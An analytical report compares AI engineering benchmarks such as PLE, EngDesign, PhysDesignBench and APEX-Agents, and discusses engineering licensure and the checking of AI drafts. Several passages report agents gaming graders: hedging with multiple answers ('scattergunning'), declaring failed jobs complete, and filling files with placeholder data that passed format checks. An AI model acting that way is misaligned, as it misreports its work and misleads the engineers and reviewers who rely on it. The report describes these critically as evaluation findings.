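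Agreement between models can also reveal wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the official key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. This check would suit PLE's fixed values. If most models calculated the same subtotal for the surety-bond memo and it was not $1,303,717.70, the rubric would probably be wrong. The check works less well for open designs, where two good answers can differ.

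These searches miss many faults. An earlier review had found 85 wrong answer keys in MMLU, and unanimous disagreement picked out only 34 of them. A model can also fail a task consistently through its own error. In all four attempts at one physics question about light of two wavelengths, GPT-5.6 Sol used the wavelength it was supposed to exclude. An engineer has to read the suspicious tasks to tell faulty grading from model errors.

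No outside group appears to have published such an audit of PLE as of early December 2026. Rogge ran six open models on the benchmark, which tests the models and the software around them but does not show whether the reference answers are right. Engineers could start an audit with the 29 public tasks, because anyone can read their graders.

The other 56 tasks are private, and Ghosh points out that private methods and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. Even if an audit found no faults in the public tasks, that would be only limited evidence about the private ones. If Google chose the public tasks at random and three of the 85 were faulty, the chance that all three were private would be more than one in four. With seven faulty tasks, the chance that all were private would still be about one in 20. Google could let a few independent engineers inspect the private tasks under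 a confidentiality agreement, which would test their quality without releasing them.

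## What other tests of engineering work have found

Until outside engineers audit PLE, other benchmarks are the best check on its main findings. If researchers using different tasks and graders see the same patterns, those patterns are less likely to result from errors in PLE's grading. Since 2025, several groups have tested AI on engineering problems ranging from exam questions to optical chip design.

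### Problems with a set answer

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,760 written problems sorted into three levels. Level 1 problems, such as calculating the energy a drone uses in 30 minutes at 200 watts, need a single formula.

Level 2 problems take several steps. In one, a drone flies 6 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour. It uses 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half, and its battery holds 8,000 milliampere-hours at 11.1 volts. Each half takes six minutes, so the drone uses 21.6 watt-hours on the first half and 18 on the second, or 39.6 in total. The battery holds 88.8 watt-hours, which is enough.

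Level 3 has 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions, with incomplete information and conflicting goals. The problems have no single right answer, so language models score the answers against the competitions' marking schemes, and people review the scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models, all now old. Most got 70% to 90% of Level 1 right. The best, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, exceeded 80% on Level 2. On Level 3 the leaders scored about 7, compared with 8.74 for the human experts. The human standard was high, because the answers came from prize-winning competition entries and top students.

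The researchers also rewrote the Level 1 and Level 2 problems to find out why models failed. One version changed the numbers and the setting, another supplied the formulas and definitions, and a third left only the mathematics. On Level 2, the small model Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 11.4% when the numbers and setting changed. It rose by 16.6% with the formulas and definitions supplied, and by a further 15.5% when only the mathematics remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score never changed by more than 2.5%. The small model's main difficulty was turning a description into equations, which the better models of 2025 could largely do for short, self-contained problems.

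Zhou and colleagues left out drawings and any problem too long for the models of the time, whereas PLE folders are full of such material.

### Designs checked by simulation

A design problem usually has many acceptable answers, so a grader cannot check a design against an answer key. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated each design instead. Their benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, from robotics to operating systems. If a model designs a controller, for example, the grader runs it and measures how fast the system settles and how far it overshoots.

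OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4% of the time. All 12 models failed all five tasks on analogue chips, which process continuously varying signals. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by cause. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up between 55% and 67% of the failures, and arithmetic errors made up at most 9%.

They also let four models revise their designs after seeing the score, measurements and simulation log from each attempt. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds, though it still failed on the analogue chips. PLE gives agents no such feedback, so it may be difficult partly because agents have to find their own mistakes.

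*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gives current models feedback as they work. The agent can submit a limited number of trial designs and see which checks they fail. There are 26 tasks, most of them on chips that guide light. In 16, the agent designs a device from a specification, and in the other ten it rebuilds a device from a published paper. In one design task, the agent must design a chip that sorts four wavelengths of light into four channels, using tiny rings that electric heaters tune. Separating the channels more cleanly may take more power or disturb the neighbouring channels.

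GPT-6 Astra submitted a valid design for all 16 design tasks, but only two came within 5% of every performance target. The checker returned 148 error reports on its trial designs, about nine per task, and the agent had corrected all of the faults by the end. These results suggest that a strong agent in PLE could remove rule violations if it had a checker during the run, though its valid designs might still perform poorly. The evidence is indirect because nobody ran the same tasks without the checker.

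GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed five of the 26 tasks (19.2%), and no model passed more. On the ten rebuilding tasks, all 11 combinations of model and harness produced only valid designs, but none passed more than three. A language model reviewed 24 of the runs that had failed to beat the published device, and in 21 it found no faulty behaviour other than ignored instructions. Those agents had tested and revised their designs reasonably enough but still produced worse devices than the original researchers had.

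Momeni and colleagues also raised the limits for one weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, from two hours to four and from 40 trial submissions to 60. It then produced six valid designs instead of three, but still failed the other ten tasks.

Changing the harness made little difference to average scores. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 37.9% on the design tasks with a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent and 39.3% with Codex, but it used 63% fewer tokens with mini-SWE-agent. Google also found that, for most models on PLE, the harness affected the cost far more than the score.

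*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests a different part of engineering work by giving agents 47 working designs to improve. In one task, the agent has to charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible without exceeding limits on voltage, temperature and wear. It starts with a constant current, proposes a new charging schedule, gets a simulated result and tries again. In the main comparison, each model had 100 rounds.

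Because the tasks are measured in different units, such as kilograms for a truss and seconds for a robot's movement, Chi and colleagues ranked nine models on each task and averaged the ranks. GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. The project's website, Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an average rank of 5.53. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.2% on PLE, far below the leaders, so these ranks cover an older generation of models.

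### Computer-aided design

A CAD model used in engineering has to stay correct when engineers change it. Suppose an agent draws a bracket 100 millimetres wide with a bolt hole in the middle. If it enters the hole's position as 50 millimetres, the hole will be off centre once an engineer widens the bracket. Defining the position as half the width produces an identical drawing but keeps the hole in the middle when the width changes.

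*CADEngBench* (Singh and Dubey) tests AI models on 40 tasks in CadQuery, a way of writing 3D models as computer code. Each design has to pass at four levels: the code runs and produces a proper solid, the shape is right, the design stays correct when its dimensions change, and physics formulas confirm that it would work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five AI models tested, passed 22 of the 40 tasks.

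Checking only whether code runs would have missed most of the failures of CADCoder, a specialist model for writing CAD code. Its code ran and produced a solid in 39 of 40 tasks, but it met the requirements on changing dimensions in only two and passed one task overall.

Results also depended on how detailed the instructions were. Singh and Dubey counted one pass in 60 attempts with the least detailed instructions and 20 in 60 with the most detailed. In an engineering office, an agent often gets brief instructions and has to find the missing details in the files, as it does in PLE.

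*CADEngBench* (2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, appeared in August. It has 600 tasks on single parts and 150 pairs of parts that fit together. Where a reference analysis exists, the benchmark uses finite-element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces to calculate stress and bending. It repeats the calculation as the dimensions change, to catch a bracket that is strong enough at one size but too weak at another.

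### Professional work in other fields

APEX-Agents is Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. Like the expert-written half of PLE, it uses project folders and rubrics. Its top score has risen quickly. In January 2026, Vidgen and colleagues reported a best result of 24.0%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 later led a Mercor leaderboard with 75.5%. By late October, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points.

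The test changed during those months, so the rise does not reflect progress alone. In July, Mercor noticed that models were earning extra credit by hedging. Asked for one valuation, a model might give two, one based on the mean and the other on the median. The rubric checked only whether the right figure appeared, so giving two improved the odds. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*.

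Version 1.1, released on 8 September, keeps 80 tasks per profession. Claude Fable 5.1 led at release with 68.6%. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure that each has one answer the agent can find, and a new judge gives no credit for hedged answers. Clearer tasks raised scores overall, but some older models' scores fell by more than 20% because of the new judge. Bennett and colleagues labelled 1,407 rubric items by hand to develop the judge. It wrongly failed 8.0% of good answers, up from 5.3%, which they accepted because it caught far more hedging.

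The rubrics for PLE's expert-authored tasks have the same form. An agent that put two candidate subtotals in the surety-bond memo could meet the criterion for the correct one, unless the judge objected to the other. An engineer who received that memo would have to redo the check.

The revised test also shows how reliable agents are when they repeat a job. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model at the September release, earning full marks in all four runs on 56.3% of the tasks.

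Agents' Last Exam covers more professions. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked specialists to submit completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and the researchers published about a tenth of the tasks. In their first tests, the strongest agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and fewer than 10% of the hardest. The average pass rate for all agents on the hardest tasks was below 1%.

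Those results are already old. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on the 122 public tasks of the current version, with 45.9% fully completed. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow with 43.4% each. Kimi is an open-weight model, so its result supports the suspicion that the old open-weight models at the bottom of Google's PLE table are a poor guide to how newer ones would perform.

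Only 16 of the 122 tasks are in engineering. One is to lay out a circuit board from a schematic, placing the components and routing the copper connections. The ranking combines all 122 tasks, so a model could rank first without being especially good at the engineering ones.

### Are the earlier engineering tests nearly saturated?

Han and colleagues justify PLE partly by arguing that most earlier engineering tests are saturated, or nearly so, meaning that the leading systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. They cite Frontier-Eng, where the top agent improved on the baseline in 97.9% of cases, and Level 2 of EngiBench, where the strongest models score above 80%.

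The first figure equals 46 of 47 tasks, but the baseline is just the agent's starting design, and some of these designs are very weak. One task is to run a data centre with lower carbon emissions and water use. The starting controller never postpones computing work, cools just enough to prevent a shutdown and never uses the battery. Chi and colleagues remark that any reasonable rule for cooling or the battery does slightly better. A saving of 1% counts as one win, the same as a saving of 30%.

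The rankings suggest that the designs still had plenty of room for improvement. On 43 of the 47 tasks, one model found a better design than the other eight. If several models had reached the best possible design, there would be more ties for first place. Some margins may be tiny, but GPT-5.4, the overall leader, came within about 10% of the best score on only 33 tasks, on the researchers' adjusted scale.

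In another experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached the maximum count of wins by improving on the starting design in all 47 tasks when it had 500 rounds. But when the researchers compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 under three search methods, Opus found the better design more often with each method.

Most of gpt-oss-120b's improvements came in the first 30 rounds, and gains were close to zero after 50 to 100 rounds. This seems to favour the saturation claim, but diminishing returns for one model do not show that the task is solved. A search can stall far from the best design because the agent keeps making small changes to an approach it should have abandoned.

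Frontier-Eng also overlaps very little with PLE. Han and colleagues count only three of its tasks as belonging to PLE's disciplines, presumably the three on structures: a flat truss, a tower and a beam. GPT-5.4 ranked last of the nine models on all three. Frontier-Eng's average covers 47 tasks, many of them about computer code, scheduling or optics, so it is a poor guide to how well AI designs buildings.

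The EngiBench figure is stronger but limited evidence. Models from 2025 exceeded 80% on Level 2, so current ones are probably near the maximum. But Zhou and colleagues concluded that their benchmark was not saturated, because it still separated strong models from weak ones. On Level 3, the best models scored about 7, well below the human experts, and the small models scored under 4. Those scores are also from 2025, so they don't show how today's models would do.

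Han and colleagues have shown near-saturation only for short problems with definite answers. They offer no evidence that EngDesign is saturated. Its best published result without feedback is 34.4%, though newer models would very likely do better. They could not have considered PhysDesignBench, which came out after PLE, but its top pass rate of 19.2% shows that a simulated design test can still be hard for the models that lead PLE.

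### Work that looks finished

Across these tests, a file that opens or a simulation that runs is weak evidence of a sound design. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a set of 1,301 tasks in 26 professional design programs, agents also misjudged their own work. Most failed runs either reached the step limit or ended with the agent declaring the job complete even though its files failed the checks. Agents rarely finished tasks that required carrying work from one program into another.

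*SimuVerity* (2026) addresses the same concern with 101 tasks in Simulink, a program in which engineers simulate machines and control systems. Agents can already build Simulink models that run, so the benchmark simulates each model under its task's conditions and checks whether it meets the requirements.

The gap between partial and complete success is also wide. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. On PLE, Opus 5.5 met 91% of the constraints but met every hard constraint on only 41.3% of the items.

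Some of this agreement arises because small chances of failure add up over many requirements in any field. That cannot explain CADCoder's results, since nearly all of its designs ran and nearly all of them failed the same kind of check. Nor does it explain PhysDesignBench's 14 valid designs that missed their targets, because those had already passed every validity check, and some circuits have about 50 such checks.

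The tests therefore support PLE's broad finding that current agents produce plausible engineering work much more often than usable work. They do not confirm its exact figures, or Han and colleagues' view that hard constraints are the main obstacle. In PhysDesignBench, where agents could check for constraint violations as they worked, the strongest agents failed mostly because their designs performed poorly.

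### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The best scores on these tests range from 19% to over 80%, but they count different things.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| EngiBench, Level 2 | Correct answers | Above 80% (2025) |
| EngDesign | Designs that pass in simulation | 34.4%, o3 (2025) |
| CADEngBench, by Singh and Dubey | CAD models that pass at all four levels | 55.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
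| PhysDesignBench | Valid designs within 5% of every target | 19.2%, three models (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Tasks with full marks in one attempt | 82.4%, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Tasks fully completed | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) |
| PLE | Average partial credit | 50.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) |

A single model's scores vary almost as widely from test to test. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 50.6% on PLE, 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam and 19.2% on PhysDesignBench.

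Similar scores on different tests can have different meanings. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% on PLE and averaged 0.474 on PhysDesignBench. Momeni and colleagues score a valid design as 1/(1 + J/c), where J combines the quantities the agent should minimize and c is a reference value. In the rebuilding tasks, c is the published device's result, so a design that matches the device scores 0.5, one with half the device's J scores 0.67, and only one with a J of zero would score 1. A score of 50% on PLE has no such meaning, because partial credit for met constraints can make up most of it.

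Full marks are harder to get on a task with more criteria. If an agent met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would earn full marks on 81% of tasks with four criteria (about the average in the original APEX-Agents) but on only 34% of tasks with 21 (the average in PLE's expert-authored half). For this reason, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* separates the average share of criteria passed from the share of tasks with every criterion passed.

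PLE gives partial credit, which makes it look easier relative to APEX-Agents than it is. Opus 5.5 earned full marks on nearly three quarters of the APEX-Agents tasks in one attempt, but averaged above 90% on only seven of PLE's 85 tasks. Part of this difference arises because PLE's builders revised each co-authored task until Claude Opus 5 did badly on it. If they had accepted tasks on which Opus 5 did better, every model would have scored higher without being more capable.

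Rankings are somewhat easier to compare than percentages, but they also disagree. Gemini 4 Argon leads APEX-Agents by almost seven points and trails PLE's leader by more than seven. In PhysDesignBench, it broke physical constraints on seven of the 16 design tasks, while Opus 5.5 broke them on one. Both engineering tests show a weakness in Gemini 4 Argon that APEX-Agents, a test of office work, does not. GPT-6 Astra has a higher average score than Opus 5.5 in PhysDesignBench, but the two passed the same number of tasks and most models attempted each task only once, so the order of PLE's top two remains uncertain.

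### What PLE adds

Han and colleagues argue that earlier tests leave out much of an engineer's job, which is a better reason for a new benchmark than saturation. An EngDesign task gives the model its goals and limits in about 780 tokens, roughly a page of text. PhysDesignBench and Frontier-Eng also state what the design has to achieve. In PLE, the agent has to find the limits in a long project folder and decide which building-code clauses apply.

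APEX-Agents also has folders to search, but its rubrics only record whether a requirement is met. Han and colleagues describe two wire schedules that both pass every code check, although one costs over 20% more to install. Such a rubric would score them equally, while PLE's combined score is higher for the cheaper one if it is safe.

Frontier-Eng and PhysDesignBench also reward better designs only if they are feasible, so PLE's scoring rule is not new. PLE is new in combining this rule with long project folders and building codes. Only 37 of its 85 tasks combine all three, since the expert-authored tasks have no score for cost and four others use their own graders.

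Combining so much in one score makes a low result harder to explain, because an agent may have missed a clause, misread a drawing or chosen a poor layout and still get the same total. Google could separate these causes with an approach like EngiBench's rewritten problems, running some PLE tasks again with all the correct limits and equipment data listed in the instruction. The main difficulty would be finding the information if scores rose sharply, and the design work if they hardly changed.

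## What engineering practice requires before a design is used

PLE and the other tests end when an agent hands in its files. In an engineering office those files would be a draft, and a licensed engineer would have to take responsibility for the design before anyone built from it. Most of PLE's tasks follow practice in the United States, where each state has its own licensing law. A common template for these laws is the *Model Law* (2023) from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards.

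### From licence to building permit

An engineer usually needs a degree, two exams and several years of work to get a licence. *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)* (Naser, Ross and colleagues, 2023) describes the first exam, the FE, as a six-hour test of 110 questions for students and recent graduates. The second, the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam, has 80 questions in one discipline, and candidates normally have at least four years of experience when they take it. When Naser and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 in 2023, it correctly answered 70.9% of practice questions for the FE and 46.2% of those for the structural PE. Current models would very probably pass both exams, but they still couldn't get a licence, which a board grants to a person and can revoke.

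The law also requires a licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) cites the Model Law, which defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer must have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires "a continuous process of examination, evaluation, communication, and direction" as the work develops. Nebraska also requires the engineer to personally know the project's scope and special requirements, and to have the authority to change or reject work in progress.

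Engineers show this responsibility by stamping their seal on final drawings, specifications and reports. The law firm Baker Donelson, which compiled the sealing rules of all 50 states, quotes Alabama's rule that engineers who sign a sealed document certify that they are competent in the subject and responsible for the work. In North Carolina, engineers may seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work, according to the state's licensing board (NCBELS, 2024). The Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024) points out that responsible charge applies at every stage of a project, including stages that produce no sealed document.

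For most buildings, the owner or contractor then submits the sealed drawings to the city or county building department. Its reviewers check them against the building code and send comments, and the engineer answers the comments or revises the drawings until the department issues a permit. The permit generally does not relieve the engineer of responsibility. In some PLE tasks, the agent answers such comments, which are supplied in the task folder, but no reviewer responds with further objections.

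### What professional bodies say about AI

Professional bodies allow engineers to use AI, but the engineer remains responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers gives two reasons for this in *Policy Statement 573* (2024): AI cannot replace an engineer's training and judgement, and nobody can hold it accountable. More capable models may weaken the first reason, but not the second.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers must check its output for completeness and accuracy, protect their clients' data, and decline projects in which they have no established competence. The board considered its existing rules sufficient and wrote no new ones. ASCE (2025) also warned that over-reliance on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond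 their competence. This is a realistic danger when an agent can produce a plausible foundation design for someone who has never designed one.

NCEES adopted its own position on AI in 2025. NCEES requires engineers to check AI output independently before using it, and says the results should be verifiable, with the methods, data sources and assumptions documented. It also asks state boards to write specific rules. The full text is in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors to the state's licensees. The board reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses, but says the NCEES position is not yet part of Idaho law.

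NSPE wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Licensing boards, by contrast, have mostly dealt with the engineer who uses the software.

### The ethics case

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, must write a report on a groundwater contaminant at a site and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. Because the mentor who used to review A's drafts has retired, A has one AI tool draft the report and another, which A has never used before, draft the plans and specifications.

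A checks the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles, but reviews the plans only briefly. The client is satisfied with the report, although it needs small edits and seems to the client to have been written by two people. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The board judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text, but had put the client's information into an open tool without permission and had left out technical citations. The board accepted the use of the drafting tool for the plans, but found that A had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the work.

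The opinion is less clear on whether A should have told the client about using AI. In its discussion, the board argues that A should have disclosed the tools' use because they shaped the documents so much. In its conclusion, the board finds no ethical duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, and only recommends that engineers consider doing so.

The board compares an AI tool to an engineering intern. The engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, questions the proposals and accepts the result only after understanding it. The board also cites NSPE's position that reviewing drawings somebody else has prepared, without taking part in the design, does not count as responsible charge.

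That position affects how a firm could use an agent that does well on PLE. In a PLE run, the agent works alone until it hands in a finished package. An engineer who first saw the package at that point and sealed it after a careful review would not meet NSPE's definition, even if the design were perfect. An engineer who had set the constraints, approved the agent's plan and examined its intermediate results would be much more likely to meet it. The rules and statements above do not specify how often the engineer must step in while an agent works.

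### Evidence from engineering firms

Most information about AI in engineering firms comes from surveys, and much of it concerns expectations. In an infrastructure survey reported by ASCE (2025), about 35% of respondents expected more than half of their projects to use AI in design and engineering within three years. *Engineering Firms Report Rebounding Economic Confidence, Accelerating AI Investment* (Jain, 2026) describes a shift towards AI among 628 executives of US engineering and design firms. Neither finding shows whether AI has made designs better or cheaper.

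*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect. Its national survey asks people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. In architecture and engineering jobs, the saving in the second quarter of 2026 was about 3.2% of all working hours, or an hour and a quarter in a 40-hour week, counting people who do not use AI as saving nothing. These figures depend on people's own estimates, and they have moved between 1.4% and 3.9% since early 2025 without a steady trend. The second-quarter figure also predates most of the leading models in Google's comparison.

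The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, interviewed 21 people for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026). They came from engineering firms, public clients, technology companies, consultancies, insurance and law, and licensing authorities. The interviewees agreed that engineers remain responsible for work that AI helped produce, though such a small, hand-picked group cannot show how common that view is. Public clients cared little whether a firm used AI, and one said, "I care whether the answer is right."

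A trial at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes jet engine parts, shows two ways of supervising an agent. In *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), two engineers used an agent to prepare new load data for a strength analysis of an engine part. The data differed from the previous delivery in file format, units and the names of some points in the model, and the engine manufacturer had asked for a correction factor of 1.04 on one set of forces. An ordinary script would have missed the change of units and the correction factor without giving an error message.

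The first engineer asked the agent for a plan, approved its seven steps and checked the files at the end. The second asked for one step at a time and inspected each result before continuing. Both got the same correct output. The second engineer's method is closer to the continuous supervision in Nebraska's rule, although the first engineer also took part before the agent produced anything. The trial took place outside the US licensing system, and the researchers did not measure whether either engineer saved time.

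The agent also succeeded in all ten repeat runs on the same data. This is only limited evidence of reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would do the same about one time in 20. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend at least ten runs before a firm uses an agent, and more for more critical work.

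### A benchmark with human results

Han and colleagues report no scores or working times for engineers on PLE, but a smaller benchmark has both. For *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected building-engineering projects that practitioners had already finished. In a pilot with eight tasks, six AI models averaged 78 points out of 100, compared with 84 for the engineers. An AI run took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours on each task.

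The six-point gap understates the engineers' lead on most of the tasks. The engineers scored only 27 and 56 on two of the eight tasks, because the scoring thresholds were set close to their own results, so they must have averaged about 98 on the other six. The agents did at least as well as the engineers on the two low-scoring tasks, so their average on the other six cannot have been much above 90. The engineers' 100% success rate was guaranteed, since a task entered the benchmark only if the engineer's own work passed.

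The difference in time should also be read with care, because the agents worked from detailed requests that the practitioners wrote after finishing the projects, with another AI system asking them questions. The median request took 65 minutes to write. On the same tasks, the agents succeeded in 76% of runs with the detailed requests but only 5% with the practitioners' original ones. Many of the failures came from deliverables in the wrong form, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones, where an engineer would probably have asked the client what was wanted.

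PLE's instructions specify the files in advance, so agents may score higher on it than they would on a typical office request. Buildrix's tasks also differ from PLE's. Five of the eight concern operating and controlling buildings, and none requires a package of construction drawings.

### Why 50% is not half an engineer

A good human score on PLE might be well below 100%. On most co-authored tasks, meeting the constraints earns 40% of the score and low cost or good performance earns the other 60%, so an engineer who met every constraint and achieved half the possible saving would score 70%.

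Even with a human score for comparison, 50.6% would not show what share of an engineer's job AI can do, since it is an average of partial credit. PLE also leaves out site visits, conversations with the client and other designers, and the months of revisions that follow a first submission, all of which are part of responsible charge.

For similar reasons, the cost of about $17 per task cannot be compared directly with an engineer's fee. The fee pays for a design that somebody has checked and will answer for, and often for professional insurance as well. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, $17 buys about seven minutes of an engineer's time, so almost any serious check costs more than the run. Mercor's payments to its engineers cannot be used as the fee either, because they covered building and checking the tasks. Google could have asked the same engineers how long each task would take them.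 *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), Mercor's earlier benchmark of professional work, reports that its tasks would take an expert between one and eight hours, with an average of 3.5.

### What it costs to check a draft

Even Claude Opus 5.5 met every hard constraint on only 41.3% of its items, so a reviewer has to expect failures without knowing where they are. Suppose a design meets 27 of the 30 constraints in its package, and each constraint takes ten minutes to check. A reviewer who doesn't know which three failed would have to check all 30 instead of only those three, which takes five hours and costs $750 at the same assumed rate.

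A spot check would save time but miss too much. If the reviewer checked ten of the 30 constraints at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three failures would be 72%, but the chance of finding all three would be only 3%. That is enough to send a bad package back, but far from enough to justify sealing one. If a better agent broke only one constraint, the same spot check would miss it two times out of three. Better agents would therefore reduce the time spent on repairs long before they reduced the time spent on checking.

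The ACEC Research Institute expects errors to become harder to spot as AI-generated work becomes more accurate and persuasive. In a similar case from Jiang and colleagues' pilot, nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values when the agents could not reach a weather service. The agents had collected none of the data, but the files passed the format checks and earned 50 points, and a reviewer who looked only at the layout would not have noticed the problem.

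Software can do part of the checking much faster than a person, such as finding clashes in a 3D model or recalculating the voltage loss of every cable. The lists of requirements that agents submit with PLE's co-authored tasks, which resemble the documentation that NCEES asks for, would also help the reviewer. But neither the software nor the lists would reveal a requirement that the agent had overlooked and nobody had programmed into the software. To find one, the reviewer has to know the project documents, and learning them is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

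### How to test whether drafts save time

Imperfect drafts can still be useful. Senior engineers already check and correct drafts from junior colleagues, so only the additional checking and repair counts against the agent. If a job takes an engineer 20 hours from scratch, and the agent's draft needs five hours of checking and four of repairs, the engineer saves 11 hours. If the job takes eight hours from scratch, a draft that needs the same checking and repairs adds an hour. Agents are therefore most likely to help with designs that take a long time to produce but little time to verify, such as the layout of pipes and cable trays in a crowded ceiling.

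Nobody has measured these times on PLE. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call for a controlled study comparing the accuracy, completion time and confidence of the same engineers working with and without an agent. PLE's 29 public tasks would suit such a trial. Each engineer would do some tasks from scratch and others from an agent's draft, in random order, and timing would end when the engineer was willing to seal the result. Other engineers, not knowing which designs had started as drafts, would then look for remaining safety faults, because a saving in time would mean little if the sealed designs contained more faults.

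A third set of tasks could come with the draft and a list of the constraints it failed. Comparing the times for the second and third sets would show how much longer the work takes when engineers have to find the faults themselves. With 30 engineers, four tasks each, ten hours per task and $150 an hour, the trial would cost about $180,000 in fees, roughly half of what the engineers received for writing and checking PLE's tasks. The designs made from scratch would also give PLE its first human scores.
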